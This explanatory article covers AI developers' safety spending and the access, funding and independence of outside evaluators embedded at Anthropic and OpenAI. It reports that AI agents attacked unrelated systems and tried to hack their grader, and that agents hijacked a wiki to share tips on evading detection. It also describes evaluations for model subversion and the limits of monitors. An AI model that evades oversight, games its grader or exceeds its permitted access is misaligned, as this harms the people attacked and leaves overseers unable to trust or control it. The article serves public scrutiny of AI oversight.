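# Industry spending on AI safety and the independence and effect of outside evaluators

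## What independent evaluation of AI developers is and how it moved inside the companies

Independent evaluation of AI developers is the assessment of an AI company's models or safety practices by an outside organisation. It mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For several years evaluators worked mainly from outside the companies. A developer let them test a model for some days before its release, and they reported what they found. In September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access close to an employee's. Developers and at least one large consultancy, Accenture, have also announced multi-year spending on AI safety.

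### Why a developer's own tests leave a problem of trust

Researchers usually evaluate an AI system by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that some evaluations measure what a system can do, such as in hacking or biology, while others look for conduct such as lying or carrying out tasks that nobody assigned, and still others examine the company's safety procedures. Evaluators often use red-teaming, which means trying to make a model or safeguard fail in order to find its weaknesses. Safeguards are measures meant to prevent misuse or unwanted actions, and they include refusals, monitoring and isolation from other systems. An alignment assessment tests whether a model pursues what its developer intends, including when nobody is watching it.

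Developers do all of this themselves, and they know their own models best. But readers have to trust the company about which tests it ran and which results it chose to publish. Most developers publish a "system card" with each new model, a report that includes test results, often with little detail on how testers reached them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has acknowledged that although his company's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

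Even if a company published everything, its test results could still be hard to interpret. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised this problem in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, about the system card for Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Anthropic ran the same tests on many checkpoints (versions of the model saved at different points in training) and used the results to guide further training. It seemed to follow an unstated rule of training until a checkpoint passed enough of the tests, then releasing that checkpoint. If so, the released model was bound to pass, whether training had removed a fault or had only taught the model to pass those particular tests. An outside evaluator can help, but only with tests that the developer has not trained against.

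An evaluator is independent to the extent that it can choose its questions, reach its conclusions and publish them without gaining or losing anything based on what the developer thinks of them. Being a separate organisation is therefore not enough, and an evaluator can be largely free to reach its own conclusions but have very little say in which questions it studies.

### Four kinds of work, and who does it

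The oldest and most common kind of independent evaluation is a test of a model before release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, ran one on OpenAI's Astra model. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to five business days. SecureBio narrowed the scope (the questions, models, records and period that an evaluation covers) and in the end got four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

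A review of safety commitments looks at the company as well as the model. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to add safeguards when its models reach certain levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A reviewer can check whether those safeguards exist and whether the company's account of the remaining risk is sound. The evaluator METR has done similar work. It questioned the methodology of a risk report but still affirmed that the risk was low, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* by the newsletter writer thezvi.

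An incident investigation examines something that has already gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit then spent six days on site at OpenAI to investigate, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Embedded evaluation places an outside evaluator's staff inside the developer, with access to some internal systems, records and people. According to NPR, Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, announced in mid-September 2026, was the first of this kind. An embedded team can in principle do any of the other three jobs. It can also observe a model during training, whereas a pre-release tester sees only the finished product, and it does not have to wait for a launch or a disaster to get access.

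A fairly small group of organisations does most of this work:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit known for measuring how long a task AI systems can complete on their own.
- Apollo Research studies whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would catch them.
- Transluce is a nonprofit AI research lab whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group.
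- Redwood Research is a nonprofit concerned with the risk that humans lose control of AI systems.
- Goodfire is a research lab specialising in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.
- Faculty is a British AI company that Accenture owns.
- The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models on behalf of their governments; both began under the name "AI Safety Institute".

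OpenAI calls such bodies "assessors".

### Voluntary testing before the summer of 2026

In 2023 the case for evaluations still had to be made, and Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, made it in a conference talk, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* (Barnes, 2023). She presented evaluations as a promising way to reduce existential risk from AI, but claimed only "some amount of traction" for the projects then under way. Governments became interested at about the same time. OpenAI and Google's DeepMind pledged in 2023 to share models with the UK government. On 1 August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next model (Engadget, *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, 2024).

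The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department. Early access would let its staff look for risks before a model's public release. TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government improve AI* pointed out a less flattering reading, that by volunteering for tests OpenAI was also getting close to its prospective regulator. OpenAI had just endorsed a Senate bill that would put the same institute in charge of creating federal AI safety rules. TechRadar thought both readings plausible.

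These arrangements were voluntary, and the developer largely set the terms. In January 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reported that companies increasingly relied on outside evaluations, but that outside evaluators often had limited access to the models, limited information and little time. It also noted that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. Evaluators still seem to be short of time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and that he expects the shortage to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, thinks the shortage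 exists because the companies have all the bargaining power.

### The summer incidents and the September pledges

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the "grader", the program that scored their performance. Amodei called the economic damage minimal, but he worried that a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

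An earlier episode bears more directly on trust. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it as a message board for tips on evading restrictions and detection. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept quiet about the incident and that outside researchers brought it to light. A pre-release test would not have helped the people outside OpenAI who needed to know about it, because the records were inside the company.

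In his essay, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. He put the evaluators first because he believed nobody could verify a promise to slow down without them. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is generous, because an evaluator invited in by a company, unlike a bank supervisor, does not answer to a public authority.

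His first step is for each frontier developer to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of third-party evaluators, such as METR. The team would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment in the training process as well as in finished models. "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now," he wrote. The evaluators would get desks, badges and company laptops, with "permissions mostly comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have", as quoted in International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Nolan adds that they would have the right to publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.

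Some press coverage slightly overstated the promise. Nolan wrote of "the same access" as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, where Amodei had written "mostly comparable". The word "mostly" leaves unclear whether the exceptions are trivial, such as personnel files, or include whatever a company most wants to keep to itself.

Altman replied on X the same day, writing "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also described pacing as a primary topic of recent discussion at OpenAI. Outlook India reports that he called independent evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt it too. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, posted "Dario is right".

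Both companies have since been judged by whether they give evaluators "employee-like access". When OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge. Mother Jones was more critical. By then the leading developers had also signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. On 30 November, in a sequel to his essay, Amodei proposed legislation that includes a role for embedded evaluators, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

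In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and observed that the man proposing the rules runs the company that is currently winning the race and preparing to go public. Embedded evaluators partly answer this objection because they bring in people from outside the company. How well they answer it depends on how much the company controls who they are and what they are allowed to examine.

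### From money to a changed decision

Whether an announcement of safety spending leads to a safer model depends on several arrangements, each of which can fail separately. The money may be new, or the company may have relabeled existing work. Evaluators may be limited in what they can examine and for how long. The company may keep their findings private. It may also choose and pay the evaluators itself, and the two sides may have other ties through business, friendships or former jobs. Finally, the company may or may not act on the findings.

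Success at one point of this chain does not mean the whole chain succeeded. A large budget is the simplest example. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing resources to safety research. According to TechRadar, the pledge was specifically for the internal team whose leaders later resigned, and OpenAI disbanded that team in 2024. Altman afterwards kept the 20% figure but described it as going to "safety efforts across the entire company". A bigger budget would not by itself have given SecureBio a fifth day with Astra, because OpenAI controlled the access.

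Independence protects against errors that come from wanting to please the developer, but even a fully independent evaluator faces limits on what tests can show. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is difficult to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test them in contexts where the models believe nobody is watching. Evaluation is still worth having. Mallen also thinks there is now "pretty strong evidence" that when current models game their tasks, they are not doing so for any very long-term goal, and Stosz counts evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about safety.

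Even when an independent evaluator's finding is correct, the company decides what to do about it. A developer that learns of bad behaviour in a model might disclose it, postpone the release, or do neither. Companies also sometimes change course for reasons of their own. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, Common Dreams reported. Crediting such a delay to outside evaluation would require knowing what an evaluator found, when the company heard of it, and what the company had planned before then.

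## How much developers and consultancies have committed, and what the sums mean

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic and Accenture announced that Accenture staff would work inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators. The companies wrote that they "expect to invest" at least $1 billion each over five years. Reuters described them as "each committing" the money, and editors added the two sums together in headlines above the Reuters text, including Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) and CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*. "Expect to invest" is weaker than "committing" and limits what anyone can later hold the companies to.

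### What the companies wrote

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the money is for "building capacity in this area". The preceding sentences are about evaluating Anthropic's models, so "this area" most naturally means independent evaluation. On that reading, the money could pay for hiring and training evaluators, computing time for their tests, or software to run them, but not for Anthropic's own alignment research.

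Accenture used broader terms. Its press release describes the companies as investing "in AI safety" and, in the line under the headline, "in building AI safely". Accenture has about 9,000 clients, many of which want help with AI, so it could describe a good part of its ordinary work as building AI safely. The difference in wording may be no more than loose drafting, but the broader phrase would make it easier for Accenture to show that it had spent the billion, if it ever has to.

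Legally, Accenture's $1 billion is a forecast. The press release ends with a notice about forward-looking statements, which lists "expects" among the words that mark a forecast and says that these statements are not "promises that goals or targets will be met". US law gives listed companies some protection from shareholder lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided the companies label them as forecasts and warn readers about the risks. Listed companies routinely attach such notices to announcements, so this one is not a sign of bad faith.

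The $2 billion combines each company's forecast of its own spending and is not the price of a contract. Neither company limited that spending to work with the other. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is non-exclusive, and that Anthropic will bring in other evaluators while Accenture does similar work for other developers. Some of Anthropic's billion may therefore go to organisations other than Accenture, and some of Accenture's may pay for teams at Anthropic's rivals.

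Anthropic said that it would fund Accenture's work directly, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The companies have not disclosed the size of the fee. Besides its effect on independence, direct payment makes the $2 billion total unreliable, because both companies could count the same money. If Anthropic paid Accenture $100 million one year and Accenture spent all of it on the embedded team's salaries, each could report investing $100 million in evaluation. The total would then show $200 million for $100 million of work. Neither company has said whether it would count the fee this way.

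For Accenture, "invest" may also have its usual business meaning. Julie Sweet, its chief executive, called embedded evaluation "an emerging area", and a firm that trains evaluators now can sell their services to other developers later. Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading after the news, Deccan Chronicle reports, which suggests that investors did not see the commitment as just a billion-dollar expense. If the investment eventually pays for itself, it is not a donation, though it can still produce good evaluations.

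The companies left out most of the details an accountant would ask for. They gave no yearly amounts, so they could spend the money evenly or leave most of it to the fifth year. They also did not say whether spending already in their budgets counts, so the billion may or may not include the salaries of existing staff at Faculty, which Accenture already owned. Anthropic acknowledged that many details of embedded evaluation "are still being worked out" and that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation".

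### Two hundred million dollars a year

If the companies spread the money evenly, each will spend $200 million a year. Accenture had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, so $200 million is about 0.29% of its revenue, or roughly one day's worth. Reporters usually quote Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. It reached $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), and $200 million is about 0.25% of that, also roughly one day's revenue.

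Anthropic looks largest when measured by its run rate, so the safety money looks smallest by that measure. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the whole of 2025 as nearly $4.6 billion and its operating expenses as $12.65 billion. Its spending on computing has since risen, reaching $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Khaleej Times, or $20 billion a year at that rate.

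| $200 million a year compared with | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture's revenue, fiscal 2025 | about $70 billion | 0.29% |
| Anthropic's run rate, 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | 0.25% |
| Anthropic's computing costs, third quarter of 2026 scaled to a year | $20 billion | 1.0% |
| Anthropic's operating expenses, 2025 | $12.65 billion | 1.6% |
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | nearly $4.6 billion | 4.3% |

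The same commitment is 4.3% or 0.25% of Anthropic's income, depending on the date. Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October alone. If the company keeps growing, a sum fixed in dollars will keep shrinking relative to everything else it does, including training models that need evaluating. The words "at least" allow either company to spend more but don't require it.

These ratios do show that both companies could afford a larger sum. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter thezvi's reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, reports that Anthropic still had about $131 billion in cash at the end of June, most of what it had ever raised. The share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion.

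Whether $200 million is enough depends on how many models need testing, how long a proper test takes, how much computing it uses, and how much the developer lets evaluators see. A percentage of revenue can't show whether the sum is enough.

The $200 million is large compared with the budgets of organisations that already do this work. It is nearly 15 times the $13.6 million that METR received in contributions in 2024, and 2.8 times the $71 million in commitments that METR has since raised over six months. Donors often pay out commitments over several years, so the $71 million may not represent a single year's income. The UK's AI Security Institute says its funding is £66 million a year.

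METR will probably receive none of Anthropic's billion, because it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Anthropic has been discussing a role for METR in embedded evaluation that METR would pay for itself, according to The Straits Times. A company can therefore have a large evaluation budget while an evaluator it works with has little money, if the evaluator's rules keep it from accepting the company's funding.

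New funding also takes time to produce more evaluators. Beth Barnes of METR has said that her organisation struggles to hire enough researchers despite the funds it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. As a rough illustration, if one evaluator costs $500,000 a year in pay, equipment and overheads, $200 million would pay for 400 of them for a year. That is about 7.5% of Anthropic's workforce of around 5,300, and nobody has that many evaluators ready to start. Accenture employs approximately 799,000 people, but very few of them can have spent their careers testing whether a frontier model deceives its users, and the company is relying on Faculty for that expertise. Ideally the new money would train more evaluators, but it could simply raise the pay of existing ones and draw them away from nonprofits and government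 institutes.

### Earlier pledges and what became of them

The best-known pledge of safety resources, OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power, went badly. OpenAI made the pledge in July 2023 and limited it to the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years. The company was buying far more chips at the time, so the 20% would have become a much smaller share of its total computing power within a year or two, even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full.

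OpenAI seems not to have kept this promise. The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the safety team, that the team never received close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing time. No outsider could check either this promise or Altman's later, broader version of it, since OpenAI never published how much computing the 20% represented or how much the team used.

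The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, made a much larger pledge in October 2025. It promised $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience", which covers protection against the risks of advanced AI. It set no deadline and did not divide the money between the two, so only an unspecified part of the $25 billion is for safety. In March 2026 the foundation said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on causes that included life sciences and jobs as well as resilience.

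Smaller pledges have generally been clearer. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several philanthropists, set up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body the four companies had founded. The fund has since made grants to outside researchers, including some for work on evaluation. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Both sums had a named recipient and a stated purpose, so outsiders could at least check whether the money arrived. But the whole AI Safety Fund would cover only about 18 days of the $200 million a year that Anthropic now expects to spend.

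Google DeepMind has tended to describe its safety work by the size of its team. Its safety researchers wrote in August 2024 that their group had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024. Without a headcount or a budget, it is hard to tell from these growth rates how much safety research the company pays for.

Large consultancies and accounting firms often announce AI spending, almost always for general purposes. In June 2023, Accenture promised $3 billion over three years for its data and AI business. That is $1 billion a year, five times the annual amount of its new safety commitment. Among the four largest accounting firms, PwC announced $1 billion over three years for its American business, and KPMG announced $2 billion over five years in a partnership with Microsoft. EY said it had invested $1.4 billion in AI, and Deloitte said it planned to spend $3 billion on generative AI through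 its 2030 fiscal year. None of the four gave a separate figure for safety in these announcements.

Most of this money goes to software, staff training and new services for clients. KPMG's more recent deal with Anthropic is typical. According to Fortune (2026), KPMG wants its staff to use AI well and trains them in a method called "Think, Prompt, Check", which ends with a person verifying the model's output. The firm has also built a program that lets junior tax staff practise on simulated clients. An accountant who catches a model's mistake makes AI a little safer for that client, but this work doesn't test whether Claude would sabotage its own evaluation. The same is true of the business group that Accenture and Anthropic formed in December 2025, when Anthropic announced that around 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Spending of this kind is general AI investment and shouldn't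 be added to the safety total.

### Why safety spending is hard to measure

Even a company that wanted to publish an honest figure for its safety spending would have trouble deciding what to include, even when counting salaries. A researcher who designs alignment tests all day clearly counts. But much of the work that makes a model refuse dangerous requests also makes it follow ordinary instructions, and the same engineers often work on both goals in the same week. Deciding how much of their time to count as safety work is partly subjective.

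Computing time is even harder to account for, because safety research at a frontier developer uses the same chips that train new models and answer customers' questions. A company can value an hour on those chips at what it paid or at what a customer would have paid, which may be much higher if demand exceeds the company's supply. The cost of tests run during training is also hard to classify. If engineers check a model for deception every few days and use the results to adjust its training, the company could record the cost as safety, training, or both.

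Security that protects a model from theft keeps it from criminals and hostile governments, and also protects the company's most valuable property. Microsoft said in 2024 that it had the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on its Secure Future Initiative, a programme to improve the security of its own products after several serious breaches. If that work counts as AI safety, Microsoft may have the largest safety programme in the world. Most people who worry about misaligned AI would not count it, but they would probably count a secure enclosure that stops an AI agent from reaching the internet, even though the same security team might build it.

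A developer's reported safety spending can depend more on what it counts as safety than on how much it spends. For example, a developer might spend $100 million a year on alignment researchers, $150 million on computing for them, $300 million on security and $450 million on making its products more reliable. Its safety budget is $250 million if it counts only the researchers and their computing, and $1 billion if it counts everything. It could therefore report four times as much safety spending without hiring anybody or running another test. If a developer announces $1 billion "in AI safety" without defining the term, readers can't tell which of these activities the figure includes.

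Some of the most important costs of safety never appear in a budget. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*, for example, attributes Anthropic's recent training delay to security concerns. The cost of such a delay is mostly the sales that a better model would have made, which accountants do not record. A comparison of safety budgets would therefore rank a company that spends heavily on evaluators but never postpones anything above one that spends little on them but loses billions by waiting.

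### What the stock-market filings give

Anthropic's move to the stock market offered the best chance so far to check these sums. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must submit to the regulator before selling shares to the American public, and it amended the filing on 2 November. False statements in such a filing can lead to lawsuits or prosecution, so its figures deserve more trust than those in a blog post.

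Reporters' figures from the filing group costs by what Anthropic bought. The Indian Express gives $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, equal to 55% of revenue. This grouping is normal and gives investors the information they want, but it combines the cost of red-teaming runs with the cost of answering customers' requests. The amended filing added many of the missing numbers, including total contractual obligations of $895.4 billion, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Even a signed contract with Accenture for the full $1 billion would be about 0.1% of that total, so Anthropic would have little reason to list it by name.

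None of these accounts of the filing includes a total for safety spending. thezvi's ten main takeaways from a close reading include Anthropic's intention to go ahead with embedded evaluators, but no sum for evaluation or for safety. He also thought that the company was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety", presumably because investors prefer to hear about profits. If he is right, a prospectus is a poor place to look for a safety budget even when one exists. A company has more reason to publicize a large safety budget when it wants to look safe to the public than when it is selling shares.

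Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the filing includes a $200 million commitment to work with governments on studying how AI changes the economy. This figure is easy to confuse with the Accenture deal, and it equals one year of the evaluation money if Anthropic spreads that money evenly. But the commitment is for research on jobs and growth, and none of it pays for testing models.

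The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is good evidence of what the company thinks could go wrong, but neither its content nor its length shows what the company spends on prevention. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* points out that companies about to go public commonly list a great many risks, though few warn of existential ones. Lawyers write these pages partly to keep shareholders from later claiming they weren't told.

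Other developers' accounts are less helpful. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026, so the public could not read its figures. Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have published accounts for decades, but each reports research and development as a single large expense that also covers work on products such as search engines or game consoles.

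### What a checkable commitment would contain

Anthropic's contracts for computing power are an example of a firm commitment. In April 2026 it agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, according to Hindustan Times. The agreement specifies the seller, the minimum amount and the dates, so Amazon can tell if Anthropic fails to pay. Anthropic owes the money "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus, which thezvi quotes from a Wall Street Journal article.

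Evaluation is harder to specify than chips, but most of the same features would apply. A checkable version of the September announcement might have Anthropic promise to pay outside evaluators at least $150 million in 2027, give the amount it paid them in 2026, and name every organisation that received more than, say, $1 million. Without the 2026 figure, nobody could tell new money from old. The promise would define evaluation narrowly enough to exclude ordinary security and product testing. It would list computing time separately, in chip-hours as well as dollars, so the company couldn't meet its target by putting a higher price on its own chips.

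Accenture would publish its own figure, minus everything it received from Anthropic, so that the two totals could be added without double counting. An outside accountant could check both figures once a year. A yearly minimum would show by the end of 2027 whether the companies were on course, whereas the current wording lets them truthfully say until September 2031 that they still expect to spend the money. If the companies wanted the effort to keep pace with their growth, they could promise a share of revenue or of computing, whichever is larger, instead of a fixed sum.

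Companies already report on pension funds, loan conditions and charitable foundations in similar detail. If OpenAI had stated in 2023 how many chip-hours its 20% commitment came to, and reported every quarter how many the safety team had used, its staff and the public would have known within months that the promise was at risk of being broken. Kahn would not have needed anonymous sources to find out.

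## What embedded evaluators are allowed to examine

When Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture in September, the two companies had a rough estimate of what they would spend on evaluation but had not settled what the evaluators would examine. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see. Over the next two months, Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote their own terms. METR has agreements with both, and the published terms give it considerably more access at Anthropic.

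### Anthropic's three levels of access

Accenture's subsidiary Faculty is to red-team Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. The September announcement also described a much broader role for embedded evaluators in general, who would observe training, follow the company's decisions about building and releasing models, and talk directly to employees.

It is unclear whether Faculty has started work. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic promised in September to give more details once the work began, but neither company appears to have announced a start date, a team size or a first question for Faculty. On 15 October Anthropic listed Faculty among the evaluators it was working with. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, according to Anthropic,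 all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage and came with less access. Faculty, which has a billion-dollar budget, therefore had less access a month after the announcement than METR, a nonprofit that takes no money from Anthropic.

Six METR researchers work inside Anthropic, with Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture (the design of the network itself). Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story.

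Anthropic is developing three levels of access, with different publication rights at each. Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations, those at the second receive more information, and those at the third have access similar to an employee's. METR is the only evaluator at the third level so far. SecureBio is at the first level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also in talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face.

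### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI gave each of its four evaluators a separate question. Apollo Research published the most detailed plan. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, although the start date was still unknown when the Russian-language site The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* covered the agreement. Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, its word for a model secretly working against its developers. thezvi quotes the claims from the announcement. In plainer words, they are:

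1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring subversion out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model reasoned its way to subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

The second and third claims partly depend on the fourth. If a model can plan subversion without any detectable reasoning, clean test results and clean internal logs are much weaker evidence that nothing happened. The first claim is about the past, so Apollo needs training records to settle it.

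METR's pilot covers a single training run, the largest reinforcement learning run OpenAI has conducted. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in that run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. It can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts, and monitoring records, and it chooses its own priorities within those limits. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. They intend it to be broader than an earlier exercise but have not yet agreed on its scope.

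Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests for post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, covering more models and giving Transluce deeper access to the tests. Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release a model. That may be the most valuable part of the plan, since even a good test doesn't improve safety if nobody consults it before a release.

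Goodfire will analyse the inside of models to monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some of its findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This looks a lot like contract work to thezvi. It may well make the models safer, but helping a company repair its models is a different job from judging them for the public.

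The table compares these terms with Anthropic's. A dash means that the announcement and the press coverage gave no figure.

| Arrangement | Question | Length | Team | Models and records | Access to staff | Internal messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture (Faculty) at Anthropic | Model evaluations, red-teaming, alignment, safeguards | — | — | Employee-level access promised in September; less by October | Direct contact promised | Not specified |
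| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | — | 6 | Roughly what internal risk teams see, minus customer data, privileged material and architecture | Staff encouraged to share information | Not specified |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Could models subvert their developers unnoticed? | 4 months | 6 | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Pre-approved staff; others only through OpenAI | None |
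| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | — | — | Checkpoints, attempts and monitoring records from that run | Not specified | None |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | 6 weeks; about 8 more intended for early 2027 | — | Selected models, tests, results, safety documents | Pre-approved researchers | None |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | — | — | "Deep access", without a detailed list | Works with OpenAI's researchers; terms not specified | None |

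The pilots are a clear improvement on ordinary pre-release testing. Six weeks is about 30 business days, whereas SecureBio had four business days with Astra. If Apollo's six people all work full time for four months, they will put in about 100 person-weeks.

### From the first negotiation to a revised scope

An embedded evaluation begins with a negotiation over scope. The evaluator can walk away, but the developer can then look for another one, so the developer usually has more bargaining power. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements to access and scope. He asked his colleagues why they were having these conversations at all after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

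Evaluators can miss a problem outside their scope even if nobody at the company is hiding it. METR's work under its agreement with OpenAI would not uncover misbehaviour that arose in a smaller training run, or that appeared only after OpenAI's staff began using a model. Apollo's third claim covers part of that gap because it concerns internal use. But Apollo is looking specifically for subversion, and an agent can also do a lot of damage through carelessness.

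The developer also has a say in who does the work. In many cases OpenAI can approve or reject each member of a research team, Mother Jones reports. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that AI companies worry evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, so some vetting is reasonable. But a developer could use the same veto to keep out a researcher known for being difficult. It might never have to, because an evaluator that wants the job may not nominate that person. Evaluators could make this pressure easier to spot by publishing how many of their nominees a developer turned down.

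Evaluators also need a secure place to work. From 21 July to 11 August, OpenAI tried one arrangement in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. The two could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had escorts on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. These precautions make theft harder, but an escort also makes it awkward for an employee to approach the evaluators with a concern. And because the company owns the devices, it could in principle see which leads the evaluators are following before they reach a conclusion.

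The developer has a great deal of discretion over which models and records it opens to evaluators. OpenAI's general list includes checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, but the individual agreements are narrower. Apollo and Transluce get "selected" models, and OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Any of these can be a good reason, but could also be used to hide an embarrassing record. An evaluator can't ask for a checkpoint without knowing that it exists. One partial remedy would be a complete index of training runs and checkpoints from which the evaluator picks some at random.

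METR's exclusions at Anthropic are narrower, but the one for legally privileged material could keep METR from seeing the frankest account of a serious incident. Companies often bring in lawyers after such an incident, and what staff tell those lawyers may then be privileged. The exclusion of model architecture may also make risks harder to assess. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that information the companies treat as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

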